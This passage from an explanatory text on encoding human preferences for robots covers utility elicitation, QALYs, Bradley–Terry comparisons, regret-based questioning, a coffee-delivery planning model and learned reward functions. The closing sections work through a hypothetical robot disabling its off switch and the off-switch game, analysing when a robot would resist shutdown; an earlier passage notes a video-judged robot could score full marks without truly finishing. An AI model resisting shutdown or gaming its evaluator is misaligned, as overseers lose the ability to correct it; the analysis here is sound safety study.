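| B | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.98 |

The interface picks B, although A is much quicker and almost as safe. A's stealth counts against it because the operator didn't ask for any. A designer who wanted sliders for a drinks robot could keep them and use the weighted sum instead.

In the user study, 24 people tried all four designs on easy and hard tasks. With the palette, sliders and prism, their blends matched the intended ones with at least 90% accuracy. Drawing waypoints was slower, less accurate and more tiring. The palette and sliders took similar time and effort, the prism was harder, and participants rated the palette easiest to use. However, participants were following written commands, such as a request for a quick and safe path. The study shows that people can express a trade-off that someone else describes to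 them, which is easier than working out their own.

### The standard gamble

Health researchers measure the utility of a state of health with the *standard gamble*, the same kind of gamble that gave Sam's black coffee its utility. A person chooses between living with an imperfect state of health for certain and taking a gamble that gives full health with probability p and death otherwise. The interviewer varies p until the person is indifferent between the two. If full health has a utility of 1 and death has a utility of 0, the state's utility equals that p. In the example in *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years*, someone who is indifferent at p = 0.8 gives the state a utility of 0.8.

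The order of the questions may influence the answers, so interviewers often alternate between high and low probabilities. In *Transhiatal vs extended transthoracic resection in oesophageal carcinoma*, a study of patients' views on two cancer operations, interviewers used a "chance board", starting with a 100% chance of perfect health and then switching to 0%.

The standard gamble was the preferred method for years because it follows directly from von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Its weakness is that people's choices don't satisfy those conditions. *A Generalized Measurement Model to Quantify Health* notes that people have difficulty with probabilities and may dislike risk. They tend to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, so a small chance of death counts for more than it should.

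They also tend to feel losses more strongly than gains. Suppose a person takes the imperfect state as the starting point and counts losses double. Full health is then a gain of 1 − U, and death is a loss of U. Indifference at p = 0.8 means

0.8 × (1 − U) = 2 × 0.2 × U

which gives U = 0.67. The usual calculation would record 0.8, making the state look better than the person thinks it is.

### The time trade-off and the quality-adjusted life year

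The *time trade-off* avoids probabilities. The interviewer asks how many years in full health would be as good as 10 years in a given state of imperfect health. Someone who would give up 2 of the 10 years to be well values that state at 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8. For short illnesses, the question can be asked in days. The survey in *Health Preferences in Transition* asked whether people would give up 2 days at the end of their life to avoid a mild case of COVID-19. It then asked those who said yes about 4 days and those who said no about 1, and finally asked everyone for an exact amount.

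Health economists use these values to calculate *quality-adjusted life years*, or QALYs, by multiplying the time a person spends in a state by the state's value. Full health is 1, being dead is 0, and states people consider worse than being dead have negative values. Five years at 0.8 make 4 QALYs and six years at 0.6 make 3.6, so by this measure the shorter, healthier life is better. With QALYs, the sepsis adviser could distinguish full recovery from survival with failed kidneys, which it can't do if its goal is only survival.

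In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) uses quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) to judge whether treatments are worth their cost. It has raised its thresholds to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY gained. The values are based on the EQ-5D-5L, a questionnaire that grades mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression on five levels each, giving 3,125 possible health states. In *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan (2026) valued 102 of these states through time trade-off interviews and estimated the rest with a statistical model. According to *EQ-5D population norms for England*, 1,200 adults took part, and NICE has used the new values since 27 August 2026. The new values give relatively more weight to anxiety and depression than the older UK values do. NICE acknowledges that treatments for some chronic and disabling conditions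 may now look less cost-effective.

The time trade-off has biases too. It assumes that a year in a given state is worth the same however long the state lasts, but a person might tolerate severe pain for a month and not for a decade. Loss aversion also affects the answers. If someone who counts lost years double would give up at most 2 of 10 years for full health, then 8 × (1 − U) = 2 × 2 × U, so U is again 0.67 instead of 0.8. People may also care less about years in the distant future, which is called discounting. Lipman, Attema and Versteegh (2022), in *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off*, measured loss aversion and discounting in 150 members of the public to correct their answers.

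The two methods also give different results. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, asked 99 students to imagine having 20 years left to live with slight problems in walking and usual activities. The average value of this state was 0.75 by the standard gamble and 0.665 by the time trade-off. This difference could decide whether a health service pays for a treatment. A £100,000 treatment that restores someone in this state to full health for ten years gains 2.5 QALYs by the standard gamble, at £40,000 each. By the time trade-off it gains 3.35, at about £30,000 each, which is within NICE's range.

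The researchers then measured each student's loss aversion, distortion of probabilities and attitude to future years, and corrected for all three. The two values fell to 0.506 and 0.492, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that they had identified the main causes of the disagreement. But 0.5 may not be the right value, since the official Dutch figure for the same state is 0.876. The students' answers also contained ordinary mistakes, as 29 of them valued one state below another that was at least as bad in every respect.

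### Comparing two outcomes at a time

A simpler method, which spares people from thinking about death, is to offer Sam two deliveries and ask which is better. Suppose Sam would rather wait 5 more minutes than have a spill, but would rather have a spill than wait 20 more minutes. A spill is then as bad as waiting somewhere between 5 and 20 minutes. The next question should test the middle of this range, at about 12 minutes. If Sam would rather wait 12 minutes than have a spill, the range becomes 12 to 20, and the next question tests 16. Halving the range four times narrows it from 15 minutes to less than one.

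Halving the range works well only if every answer is right. Suppose Sam's true value is 10 minutes, but Sam mistakenly chooses the 12-minute wait. The range becomes 12 to 20, which excludes the true value, so the estimate will approach 12 even if every later answer is correct. To avoid this, the system can treat each answer as evidence that could be wrong, which requires a model of how often people make mistakes.

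### The Bradley–Terry formula

The usual choice is the *Bradley–Terry model*. It gives each option a score r and assumes that a person prefers A to B with probability

P(A ≻ B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a larger difference makes the choice more predictable. Turned round, the formula gives the difference in scores from the frequency of choices:

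r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P))

Suppose that over many deliveries Sam prefers a 5-minute wait to a spill 88% of the time, and a spill to a 20-minute wait 73% of the time. Let each minute cost c and a spill cost s. Since ln(0.88/0.12) is about 2 and ln(0.73/0.27) is about 1,

- s − 5c = 2
- 20c − s = 1

Adding the equations gives 15c = 3, so c = 0.2 and s = 3. A spill is as bad as 15 minutes.

The range of 5 to 20 minutes came from the questions, each of which traded minutes against a spill. The figure of 15 depends on the assumption that the same difference in scores always makes Sam equally consistent. If Sam finds long waits harder to imagine, a given difference might produce only half the log-odds in the 20-minute question. The second equation would then be 20c − s = 2, and the same answers would put a spill at 12.5 minutes. When two options have no common unit such as minutes, the estimated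 strength of the preference depends entirely on this assumption about errors. That is why Whitfill and Slocum objected to inferring the strength of a preference from how often people express it.

Robotics researchers usually apply the formula to the total reward of two short clips of behaviour. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a case where it fails. Five volunteers compared clips of a robot, with each clip's total reward displayed above it as a tie-breaker. In some comparisons, most of them still chose the lower-scoring clip because the robot's movements in the other looked clumsy or indirect. The formula would treat these choices as errors, but when most volunteers make the same choice, they probably care about something the reward leaves out. The designer should then return to the list of objectives instead of collecting more comparisons.

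### Narrowing several weights at once

If Sam also cares about getting the right drink, there are two unknown numbers, and the range becomes an area. Suppose a spill is worth between 5 and 20 minutes and a wrong drink between 0 and 40. On a graph these limits form a rectangle, and every point inside it is a possible pair of weights. The designer asks whether Sam would rather have the wrong drink, or the right one with a spill and 8 extra minutes. If Sam chooses the spill and the delay, then

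spill + 8 ≤ wrong drink

This is a straight line across the rectangle, and it rules out every point on one side. The line passes close to the middle, so either answer removes about half the area.

Shi and Knox, whose procedure for choosing measurements has already supplied the list of outcomes, use this approach to fit any number of weights. If x(τ) is the list of measured outcomes for a delivery τ and w is the list of weights, an answer that τ⁺ is better than τ⁻ means

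w · (x(τ⁺) − x(τ⁻)) ≥ 0

After each answer, the algorithm finds a central point in the remaining region and plans a cut through it. It then makes up two deliveries whose difference matches the cut. Since the deliveries are imaginary, the designer can round the numbers and keep them close to situations Sam knows.

The number of questions grows in proportion to n log(nR/ε), where n is the number of weights, R the size of the starting region and ε the acceptable error. Cutting the acceptable error to a tenth therefore adds only a fixed number of questions per weight. Doubling the number of weights slightly more than doubles the number of questions, which is another reason to keep the list of measurements short.

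Shi and Knox guarantee that a person's answers never conflict. Every cut goes through the region of weights that are still possible, so some weights remain whichever way the person answers. Shi and Knox present this as an advantage, and it does keep the calculation simple. But a careless answer can permanently remove the true weights, and no later contradiction will reveal the error. A designer who uses the method with real people should deliberately repeat a few questions.

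### Stopping when more precision wouldn't help

Learning Sam's exact weights is often unnecessary, because many different weights lead to the same decision. Regan and Boutilier, in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, propose asking only until the remaining uncertainty can't cost much. They measure this cost as *regret*, the difference between the value of the chosen policy and the value of the best policy for the person's true preferences. The robot doesn't know those preferences, so it considers the worst case among all reward functions that fit the answers so far, and picks the policy f that keeps the worst case as small as possible:

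minimise over f: max over r of (best value under r − value of f under r)

Suppose the robot has three ways to drive, and so far knows only that a spill is as bad as 5 to 20 minutes. Each cost below is the delivery time plus the chance of a spill times its cost in minutes:

| Driving style | Minutes | Chance of a spill | Cost if a spill equals 5 minutes | Cost if a spill equals 20 minutes | Largest regret |
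|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | 3 | 40% | 5 | 11 | 3 |
| Normal | 5 | 20% | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| Very slow | 8 | 0% | 8 | 8 | 3 |

The robot drives normally, which is at most 1 minute per delivery worse than the best choice. If the office can accept that, the robot doesn't need to ask any more questions. If not, it asks whether Sam would prefer a spill or a 12-minute wait. If Sam prefers the spill, the range becomes 5 to 12 minutes, and hurrying has a maximum regret of 0.4 minutes. If Sam prefers the wait, the range becomes 12 to 20 minutes, and driving very slowly has a maximum regret of 0.6 minutes. One question reduces the maximum regret to about half a minute, even though the range is still 7 or 8 minutes wide.

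A robot that only guarded against the worst possible outcome would drive very slowly from the start, even though this could be 3 minutes worse than hurrying.

Regan and Boutilier ask users whether the reward for an action in a given state is at least some amount b. Few users could answer that directly, but a designer can turn it into a standard gamble that needs only a yes or no. Their best strategy is to ask about rewards that are both uncertain and important to the policies under consideration. On 20 randomly generated problems with 50 unknown rewards each, it found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, and a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50. By the end, 67.8% of the original uncertainty about the rewards remained, but it could not affect the decision. In a larger problem about allocating computers, with 900 combinations of state and action, regret fell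 almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered about 12% of the combinations.

A computer answered all these questions without making mistakes, and Regan and Boutilier left the study of mistaken answers to future work. They also warn that people confuse a state's own value with the value of what it leads to. Sam might rate "the robot is in the lift" highly only because coffee usually follows.

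### How consistent the answers are

In an efficient series of questions, each question falls in the middle of the remaining range, where the options are nearly equal and people are least consistent. If a spill is worth 15 minutes to Sam and the Bradley–Terry scores above are right, Sam answers the 5-minute question correctly 88% of the time but the 12-minute question only 65% of the time. Asking the 12-minute question three times and taking the majority answer raises this to just 71%, assuming Sam doesn't remember the first answer and repeat it.

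In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers and repeated the task three days later. They chose the same answer again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better", but only 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better", which is not far above the 50% expected by chance. The sample is small, but the results suggest that it is worth recording how strongly people feel about each choice.

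Comparisons still seem steadier than scores. In the German survey by Moolla and colleagues, people were asked twice to choose between the worst state of health and being dead, and 83% gave the same answer both times, although their weights changed considerably. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), the same experts scored paintings and compared them in pairs. They agreed with one another more on the comparisons than on the scores in all 15 combinations of category and quality.

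Comparisons become hard when each option has many parts. In *Japanese value set for the Functional Assessment of Cancer Therapy Eight Dimension*, 67% of respondents found it difficult or very difficult to choose between two states of health, and 18% looked at only a few aspects. A person who overlooks spills in a long description of what a robot did will seem not to care about them. *Task Shifting, eHealth and Shared Decision‐Making* reports that 26% of 4,745 Swiss respondents failed a consistency test. People with less education and lower health literacy failed more often, so discarding the failed respondents' answers would have made the sample less representative. The researchers kept those answers, and the main conclusion was the same with or without them.

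How a system presents the options also matters. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) found that people who judge spoken answers tend to favour the one they heard last. Moderate reliability required three or four raters per item, and good reliability cost about nine times as much as a single rater. A robot that asks its questions aloud should therefore vary the order of the options.

These errors don't always do much harm. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) trained programs on ratings from eight people and found that they performed only slightly worse than programs trained on error-free simulated ratings. Choosing wrongly between nearly equal options also tends to do little harm. If a spill is worth 15 minutes and Sam answers the 12-minute question wrongly, the robot hurries and loses 1 minute per delivery compared with the best choice. That is more than the 0.4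 minutes the robot calculated, but probably not enough for anyone to complain.

### Inferring preferences from behaviour

A program can also learn preferences from people's choices, without asking questions. Suppose Sam walks eight minutes to the far café for a cappuccino when the near machine would provide a black coffee in two. If Sam chose freely and knew about both options, Sam values the cappuccino over the black coffee by at least six minutes. Each choice like this narrows the possible weights just as an answer would, and Regan and Boutilier's method can use these constraints.

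The calculation assumes that Sam is acting optimally and that the program knows what Sam is trying to achieve. But Sam may enjoy the walk, or may not know that someone has repaired the near machine. A doctor may choose a low dose for fear of a lawsuit, and a program that infers preferences from discharge summaries can make similar mistakes. Behaviour is convenient evidence because people provide it without extra effort, but it usually has more possible explanations than an answer to a specific question.

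People also reveal preferences by correcting a robot while it works. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes systems that treat a push on the robot as evidence about the person's weights and immediately update their estimate of those weights. Suppose the coffee robot passes 30 centimetres from a desk, and someone pushes it onto a path a metre from the desk that takes four seconds longer. The system can treat the push as a choice of the new path over the old one, which implies that the extra space is worth at least four seconds to that person.

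The paper adds another kind of correction, in which the person moves something in the robot's surroundings instead of the robot itself. Someone might move a laptop away from the edge of a desk as the robot approaches. The robot then has to judge whether the person was worried about a spill or just wanted to use the laptop.

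## Specifying a coffee-delivery robot

A designer can specify a coffee robot by writing an explicit model of the whole job, by marking the robot's attempts as successes or failures, or by giving it instructions in words. The model takes the most work to write, but other people can see and question the designer's choices because every trade-off has a number.

### An explicit model of coffee and rain

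Dearden and Boutilier, in *Abstraction and Approximate Decision Theoretic Planning*, describe a robot that serves someone in an office across the street from a coffee shop. Six yes-or-no facts make up the state:

- the robot is in the office (otherwise it is at the shop)
- the robot has coffee
- the user has coffee
- it is raining
- the robot has the umbrella
- the robot is wet

These give 2⁶ = 64 states. The robot has four actions, and all of them can fail:

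| Action | Chance of success | What else can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the other location | 90% | In rain without the umbrella, the robot gets wet 90% of the time |
| Buy coffee at the shop | 80% | Nothing changes |
| Deliver coffee in the office | 80% | The robot keeps the coffee (10%) or spills it (10%) |
| Get the umbrella in the office | 90% | Nothing changes |

The reward is 0.8 if the user has coffee, plus 0.2 if the robot is dry. The robot therefore earns 1 if it delivers coffee and is dry, 0.8 if it delivers coffee but is wet, and 0.2 if it is dry but delivers no coffee.

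The robot collects this reward at every step, and each step's reward counts for 0.95 as much as the one before. Once the user has coffee, the long-run value is 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 if the robot is dry and 0.8 ÷ 0.05 = 16 if it is wet. No action dries the robot, so getting wet lowers the reward by 0.2 at every later step, for a discounted total of 4. Under the best policy, the robot therefore gets the umbrella before going out in the rain. Starting in the office with no coffee and no umbrella, this policy is worth 15.66, while leaving at once is worth about 12.6, calculated from the same figures.

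A designer who chose a weight of 0.2 because a wet robot is a minor nuisance might not expect the robot to lose 4 points by getting wet. The loss is that large because, in the model, the robot never dries. If it could dry off between trips, the same weight would justify much less caution.

Dearden and Boutilier wanted to make such models small enough to solve quickly, since every extra yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states. Their method deletes the facts that matter least to the reward, solves the smaller problem, and calculates an upper bound on the value lost. Deleting rain, umbrella and wetness, for example, would leave only 8 states. But a robot using that model would have no reason to get the umbrella. If it started in the office on a rainy day, it would lose about a fifth of the attainable value.

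### When the umbrella is worth fetching

In Dearden and Boutilier's model, the user waits however long the coffee takes. Consider a variant in which it is raining and the user leaves with probability q while the robot fetches the umbrella. To simplify the calculation, we count the reward once, at the end of the trip, and assume everything else works. If the user leaves, the robot stays indoors and dry.

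- leave without the umbrella: 0.8
- fetch the umbrella: (1 − q) × 1.0 + q × 0.2 = 1 − 0.8q

The umbrella is worth fetching if 1 − 0.8q is greater than 0.8, which means q below 0.25.

Another designer might give coffee a weight of 0.9 and dryness a weight of 0.1. Leaving at once is then worth 0.9 and fetching the umbrella is worth 1 − 0.9q, so the robot should fetch it only if q is below about 0.11. In general, the limit on q is the weight on dryness divided by the weight on coffee.

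Both designers rank the four outcomes in the same order, and their weights differ by only 0.1. But if the user leaves 15% of the time, the first designer's robot fetches the umbrella (0.88 against 0.8) and the second designer's robot goes straight out (0.865 against 0.9). The designers could find the right weights by asking the trade-off questions described earlier.

The limit also depends on how likely the robot is to get wet without an umbrella. If that probability is only 90%, as in the original model, leaving at once is worth 0.82 with the first set of weights, and the limit falls from 0.25 to 0.225. Because the model keeps probabilities and preferences separate, the designer can correct the probability without changing the reward.

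The model grows quickly when the robot has other work. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, describe an office robot that also collects mail and tidies a laboratory. Their model has five locations, five levels of tidiness and four yes-or-no facts, which make 5 × 5 × 2⁴ = 400 states. They also replace "the user has coffee" with "the user has an unfilled request for coffee". Delivering the coffee clears the request, and the user may make another later. This suits a robot that works all day, but somebody must now decide how much mess in the laboratory is as bad as one late coffee.

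### A robot that learns from success and failure

Writing a model like this is impractical for jobs such as steaming milk, where the state includes the position of every object and the behaviour of liquids. *π∗0.6*, a paper by Amin, Aniceto and colleagues at the robotics company Physical Intelligence for the 2026 Robotics: Science and Systems conference, describes a robot trained to make espresso drinks without such a model. The robot has three cameras and two arms on a fixed stand. It makes the coffee but doesn't deliver it.

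A *vision-language-action model* controls the arms. It is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in words and produces movements. The researchers trained it on tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations of many tasks, then on demonstrations of making espresso. The robot then practised by itself, and during some attempts an expert took over to correct its mistakes.

People judged each attempt against a list of criteria for the task and reduced the result to one label, success or failure. The reward at step t of an attempt that ends at step T is:

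- 0 if t = T and the attempt succeeded
- −C_fail if t = T and the attempt failed
- −1 at every other step

A successful attempt of T steps therefore scores −T, so the fastest success scores highest. The researchers chose a large penalty, C_fail, so that failures would score badly.

The score comes too late to show which movement caused a failure. Physical Intelligence's web post *π∗0.6* (2025) gives the example of the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the ground coffee. If the robot grips the portafilter at the wrong angle, the problem appears only when the robot tries to fit it into the machine.

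To find the mistake, the researchers trained a second network, the *value function*, to predict the remaining score from the current camera images and the instruction. For an attempt that will succeed, this is the negative of the number of steps left. They then calculated each action's *advantage*, which is the reward over the next few steps plus the predicted value after them, minus the predicted value before them.

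Suppose each step lasts a minute and the value function predicts 4 more minutes when the robot reaches for the portafilter:

- after a minute spent on a good grip, it predicts 2.5 more: −1 − 2.5 + 4 = +0.5
- after a minute spent on a crooked grip, it predicts 5 more: −1 − 5 + 4 = −2

The researchers labeled an action positive if its advantage exceeded a threshold for that task, and negative otherwise. During training, the robot's network received this label as an extra line of text, so it learned what both better and worse actions look like. When the robot is working, the network always receives the positive label and produces the kind of action that had that label in training. This method, called *advantage conditioning*, uses failed attempts that plain imitation would have to discard.

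Practice on the robot more than doubled the number of successful espresso drinks per hour, compared with the same model trained on demonstrations alone. Amin and colleagues report that failures fell by about half and that the final success rate was above 90%. Physical Intelligence reports the same final rate in its post but says the success rate more than doubled. These accounts are hard to reconcile. If the final rate was 90%, halving failures implies a starting rate of about 80%, while more than doubling the success rate implies a starting rate below 45%.

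The robot also made espresso continuously for 13 hours, according to the paper. The post describes an 18-hour run, from 5:30 am to 11:30 pm. Either would be impressive for a task with hot liquids and many steps. But the researchers tested the robot in the same setting where it had practised, and people still had to label the attempts and reset the equipment between them.

### What a success label leaves out

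A single success-or-failure label can't express the umbrella problem. If labellers count coffee from a wet robot as a success, fetching the umbrella only adds time and a risk that the user leaves, so the robot never does it. If they count it as a failure, going without the umbrella always fails, so the robot fetches it even when the user has a 90% chance of leaving. Neither choice can produce a limit of 0.25, because that limit depends on an outcome being worth 0.8, and the label has only two values.

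Like a bare goal, the label treats all successes alike, so the time penalty favours the quicker of two cappuccinos even if the other has much better foam. A small spill either makes the whole attempt a failure or goes unpenalised. The label also misses differences between people unless the instruction mentions them, for example if Sam would wait an extra minute for better foam and a colleague wouldn't.

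C_fail also implies a trade-off, because it sets how many minutes of waiting are as bad as a spoiled drink. Suppose one way of steaming milk takes 3 minutes and fails 5% of the time, and another takes 4 minutes and fails 2% of the time. At one step a minute, their expected penalties are 3 + 0.05 × C_fail and 4 + 0.02 × C_fail, which are equal when C_fail is about 33. A program that maximised this reward would use the faster method if C_fail were below that figure and the more reliable one if it were above.

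The robot can learn some preferences from an expert's corrections. Amin and colleagues marked every expert correction as positive, whatever the value function predicted. If the expert always wipes the steam wand before pouring, the robot may learn to do so even though the label doesn't require it. It may also learn the expert's bad habits, and the researchers acknowledge that human operators can't guarantee the best behaviour.

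Designers can also make the criteria for success stricter. In a laundry experiment, the researchers counted a folded T-shirt as a success only if the collar was centred and facing up. They started with the shirt in a position where the earlier robot often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. Adding this one preference took 1,200 attempts, whereas in Dearden and Boutilier's model the designer would change a number and solve the problem again.

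### Filling in an incomplete order

Most people would rather just ask, "Could you get me a coffee?" This request leaves out the type of drink, the size, how long Sam will wait and what to do if the machine is broken. The robot has to fill in these details from stored knowledge, from what it finds on the way, or by asking.

In *Deliberative and Conceptual Inference in Service Robots* (2020), Pineda, Hernández and colleagues describe how their robot Golem-III handles orders like this. In their main example, the robot works in a supermarket, and a customer requests a beer by asking whether it can bring one. The robot's stored rules allow alcohol only for people over eighteen, so it asks the customer's age before accepting the order.

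The robot then goes to the drinks shelf and finds that the beer is missing. At this point its ready-made plan no longer works, and it goes through three stages of reasoning:

- *diagnosis*: someone probably put the beer on the food shelf
- *decision*: tell the manager about the shelf, and still try to bring the beer
- *planning*: work out the steps, starting with a trip to the food shelf

When the beer isn't there either, the robot repeats the process, concludes that the shop has run out, and offers the customer a malt drink instead. Golem-III successfully performed a supermarket demonstration at the final of the 2018 RoboCup German Open, a robotics competition.

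Pineda and colleagues compare this step-by-step search with a quicker method, in which the robot looks up the user's preferences in its knowledge base. These preferences are defaults that new information can override. The coffee robot could store "Sam drinks cappuccino" as a default and override it with "Sam drinks tea after four o'clock" when that rule applies. Defaults save Sam from repeating the details, but if one is outdated, the robot will bring the wrong drink every day until somebody corrects the entry.

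Asking avoids this problem, but it takes time. Boutilier and Poole's *Computing Optimal Policies for Partially Observable Decision Processes using Compact Representations* includes a penalty for checking in its model of a coffee robot. The robot can't see whether the user wants coffee. It loses 1 point for fetching coffee and 0.5 for a quick check. The check gives "yes" 80% of the time when the user wants coffee and 10% of the time when the user doesn't.

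Suppose a coffee that the user wants is worth 10 points and an unwanted one is worth nothing. If p is the probability that the user wants coffee, the options are worth:

- do nothing: 0
- fetch coffee at once: 10p − 1
- check, then fetch only after a "yes": −0.5 + 0.8p × 9 − 0.1(1 − p) = 7.3p − 0.6

| Probability that the user wants coffee | Do nothing | Fetch at once | Check first | Best choice |
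|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | −0.5 | −0.24 | Do nothing |
| 12% | 0 | 0.2 | 0.28 | Check first |
| 50% | 0 | 4 | 3.05 | Fetch at once |

Checking is best only when p is between about 8% and 15%. Below that range, the robot should stay where it is. Above it, the robot should go without checking, because the unreliable check would sometimes stop a delivery the user wanted. A check that was always right would be best for any p between about 6% and 50%, and asking the user directly is nearly that reliable. The robot should therefore ask when a mistake would be serious and the user can give a clear answer, but it shouldn't ask Sam every morning about a drink Sam nearly always wants.

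### Language models that write the reward

An instruction can also describe how the robot should do the whole job, for example "finish one floor before starting the next, and keep away from the glass cabinet while carrying drinks". A designer can give the instruction to a large language model, which writes a reward function as code. The robot then learns from that reward function in a simulator.

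In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) tested a way of doing this for jobs with several subtasks. The language model receives a description of the task, part of the simulator's code, a list of possible subtasks and movements, the user's wishes, and coding advice. It then writes two reward functions. The *high-level reward* scores the choice of the next subtask and can refer to the previous one. The *low-level reward* scores each movement and can refer to the current subtask.

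For comparison, the researchers had it write an ordinary "flat" reward, which depends only on the current state and action. A flat reward can't express "finish one floor before starting the next" unless the state records which floor the robot served last.

The language model, GPT-4o, wrote 24 candidates for each version. The researchers removed code that didn't run or that used unavailable variables, trained a policy on each remaining candidate, and kept the policies that completed the task. They then counted how many of these also followed the user's wishes perfectly:

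| Simulated job | What the user wanted | Flat reward | Two-level reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering rescue supplies | Finish one type of supply before starting another, and avoid danger zones while carrying | 12.5% | 69.2% |
| Moving apples and eggs to a sink | Alternate between them, and avoid a stool when handling eggs | 0% | 62.5% |
| Making a salad | Chop the ingredients in a given order | 10.0% | 92.9% |

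Reward code can look reasonable and still fail to express the intended goal. When a flat reward depended on what the robot had delivered last, the language model often invented a variable for it or, in other cases, inferred it from the robot's current location. The flat rewards for avoiding the stool applied a penalty only when the robot picked up or put down an egg, so the robot walked past the stool without penalty.

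Part of the two-level reward's advantage comes from its access to the previous subtask, which the flat reward lacked. That doesn't explain the salad result, though, because a flat reward could express the chopping order. But its code had to use detailed coordinates to determine what the robot was chopping, and only one candidate did this correctly.

Thirty people also watched videos of the policies for the rescue and salad tasks and rated how well the policies followed the instructions, from 1 to 5. In the rescue task, the two-level policies scored 4.64 overall, against 3.46 for the flat ones. For the chopping order, the two-level policies scored 4.47, against 1.70 for the flat ones.

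These results are encouraging, but they come from simulations. More than 30% of the two-level policies that completed the rescue or sink task still departed from the user's wishes. The method cannot automatically find those policies because it selects policies only by whether they finish the task. A designer would need to watch the robot or write a separate test for each wish. Language models newer than GPT-4o probably make fewer coding mistakes, but they would still need access to the relevant information.

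### Models that score the robot from video

A model can also judge the robot's behaviour directly, which avoids the code and the human labels. In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to evaluate videos of robots. It can score one attempt from 1 to 5 for progress on the task, or compare two attempts. It can also judge answers to questions about a video, which tests whether it understands the scene.

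GPT-5-mini, a larger commercial model, labelled the training videos with scores and direct comparisons. In 20.15% of pairs, the attempt with the higher score lost the direct comparison. A robot that learned from both kinds of label would receive opposite signals about the same behaviour.

Wang and colleagues removed these conflicts by trusting the comparisons and changing the scores as little as possible to match them. Suppose three coffee deliveries have scores of 3, 2 and 5, but the comparisons rank the first delivery worst and the third best. The first two scores conflict with this ranking, so the method replaces both with their average, 2.5, and rounds up, giving 3, 3 and 5.

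This removes every reversal from the training labels, but it gives the first two deliveries the same score even though the comparison preferred the second. The researchers also prove that, before rounding, the correction never moves the scores further from the truth if the comparisons are right. The comparisons weren't always right, but they agreed with people better than the scores did, as in the studies of human judgement described earlier.

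On test videos that people had labelled, the main results for the smaller of the two model sizes were:

| Model | Correct choice between two attempts | Average error in the 1–5 score | Consistency between scores and comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward, an earlier video judge | 58.3% | 1.03 | 57.3% |
| New model, uncorrected labels | 82.4% | 1.07 | 64.8% |
| New model, corrected labels | 83.2% | 0.96 | 71.9% |
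| GPT-5-mini | 82.4% | 1.00 | 68.1% |

Most of the improvement in choosing between attempts came from adding comparisons to the training. Correcting the scores mainly made the model more consistent. Even so, the final model chose wrongly in about one in six comparisons and missed the right score by nearly a full grade on average. Its scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.42 and its comparisons at 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement.

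Wang and colleagues also used their model and RoboReward to guide a system that generates videos of what a robot might do in a task. Three people compared the results in 68 pairs and preferred those from Wang and colleagues' model about 69% of the time. Because the test used generated videos, it doesn't show how well a physical robot would learn.

A score with these errors is probably good enough to sort recordings or select attempts for a person to check. But it is a risky objective for a robot to maximise, because a delivery that looks complete on camera could get full marks even if the cup is on the wrong desk.

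### Why a coffee robot might resist its off switch

All of these methods give the robot something to achieve, and it can't achieve much after somebody switches it off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, turns this argument into a mathematical problem.

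Suppose a robot earns 1 point for delivering coffee and nothing for anything else. There is a 5% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. The robot could disable the switch first, but that takes time and leaves a 1% chance of missing the delivery. Disabling the switch gives an expected reward of 0.99, and leaving it alone gives 0.95, so the robot disables it. The robot earns nothing for staying on, but staying on helps it deliver coffee and would help with almost any other goal.

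The example shows why a machine could have a reason to resist being switched off even if no one programmed it to preserve itself, contrary to what some people had argued. To resist, though, the robot needs an action that affects the switch and a way to predict what that action will do. Dearden and Boutilier's robot has neither, since none of its four actions affects a switch and none of its 64 states represents being off. The argument therefore applies more strongly to capable machines with many possible actions than to the drinks robots now in offices.

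Designers of simpler robots should still decide how to score an attempt that a person stops. If they score it as a failure, the robot learns to avoid whatever made the person stop it, which is usually what the designers want. But if the robot can block its stop button or stay out of the person's reach, the scoring gives it an incentive to do that instead.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot should try to maximise what the person wants while remaining uncertain about what that is. In their game, the robot is considering an action whose value to the person is U. It has three choices:

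- act at once, without allowing the person to intervene, for a value of U
- switch itself off, for a value of 0
- tell the person its plan and wait, so that the person can allow it (U) or switch the robot off (0)

Suppose the coffee robot is about to enter a meeting room. It estimates a 60% chance that the people inside would welcome coffee, worth 10, and a 40% chance that entering would ruin a job interview, worth −10.

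- act at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- switch itself off: 0
- wait for the person's decision: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot does best by waiting, because a person who knows about the interview will stop it exactly when it should stop. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use Δ for the advantage of waiting over the next best choice. If the person always decides correctly, Δ is the smaller of the expected gain from good outcomes (here 0.6 × 10 = 6) and the expected loss from bad ones (0.4 × 10 = 4), so here it is 4. Δ is then never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks both good and bad outcomes are possible.

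The result depends on the robot treating the person's decision as information. If the robot believed that people press the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth half of 2, or 1, and acting at once would be better. The robot would then try to prevent being switched off, just as it would try to prevent a power cut.

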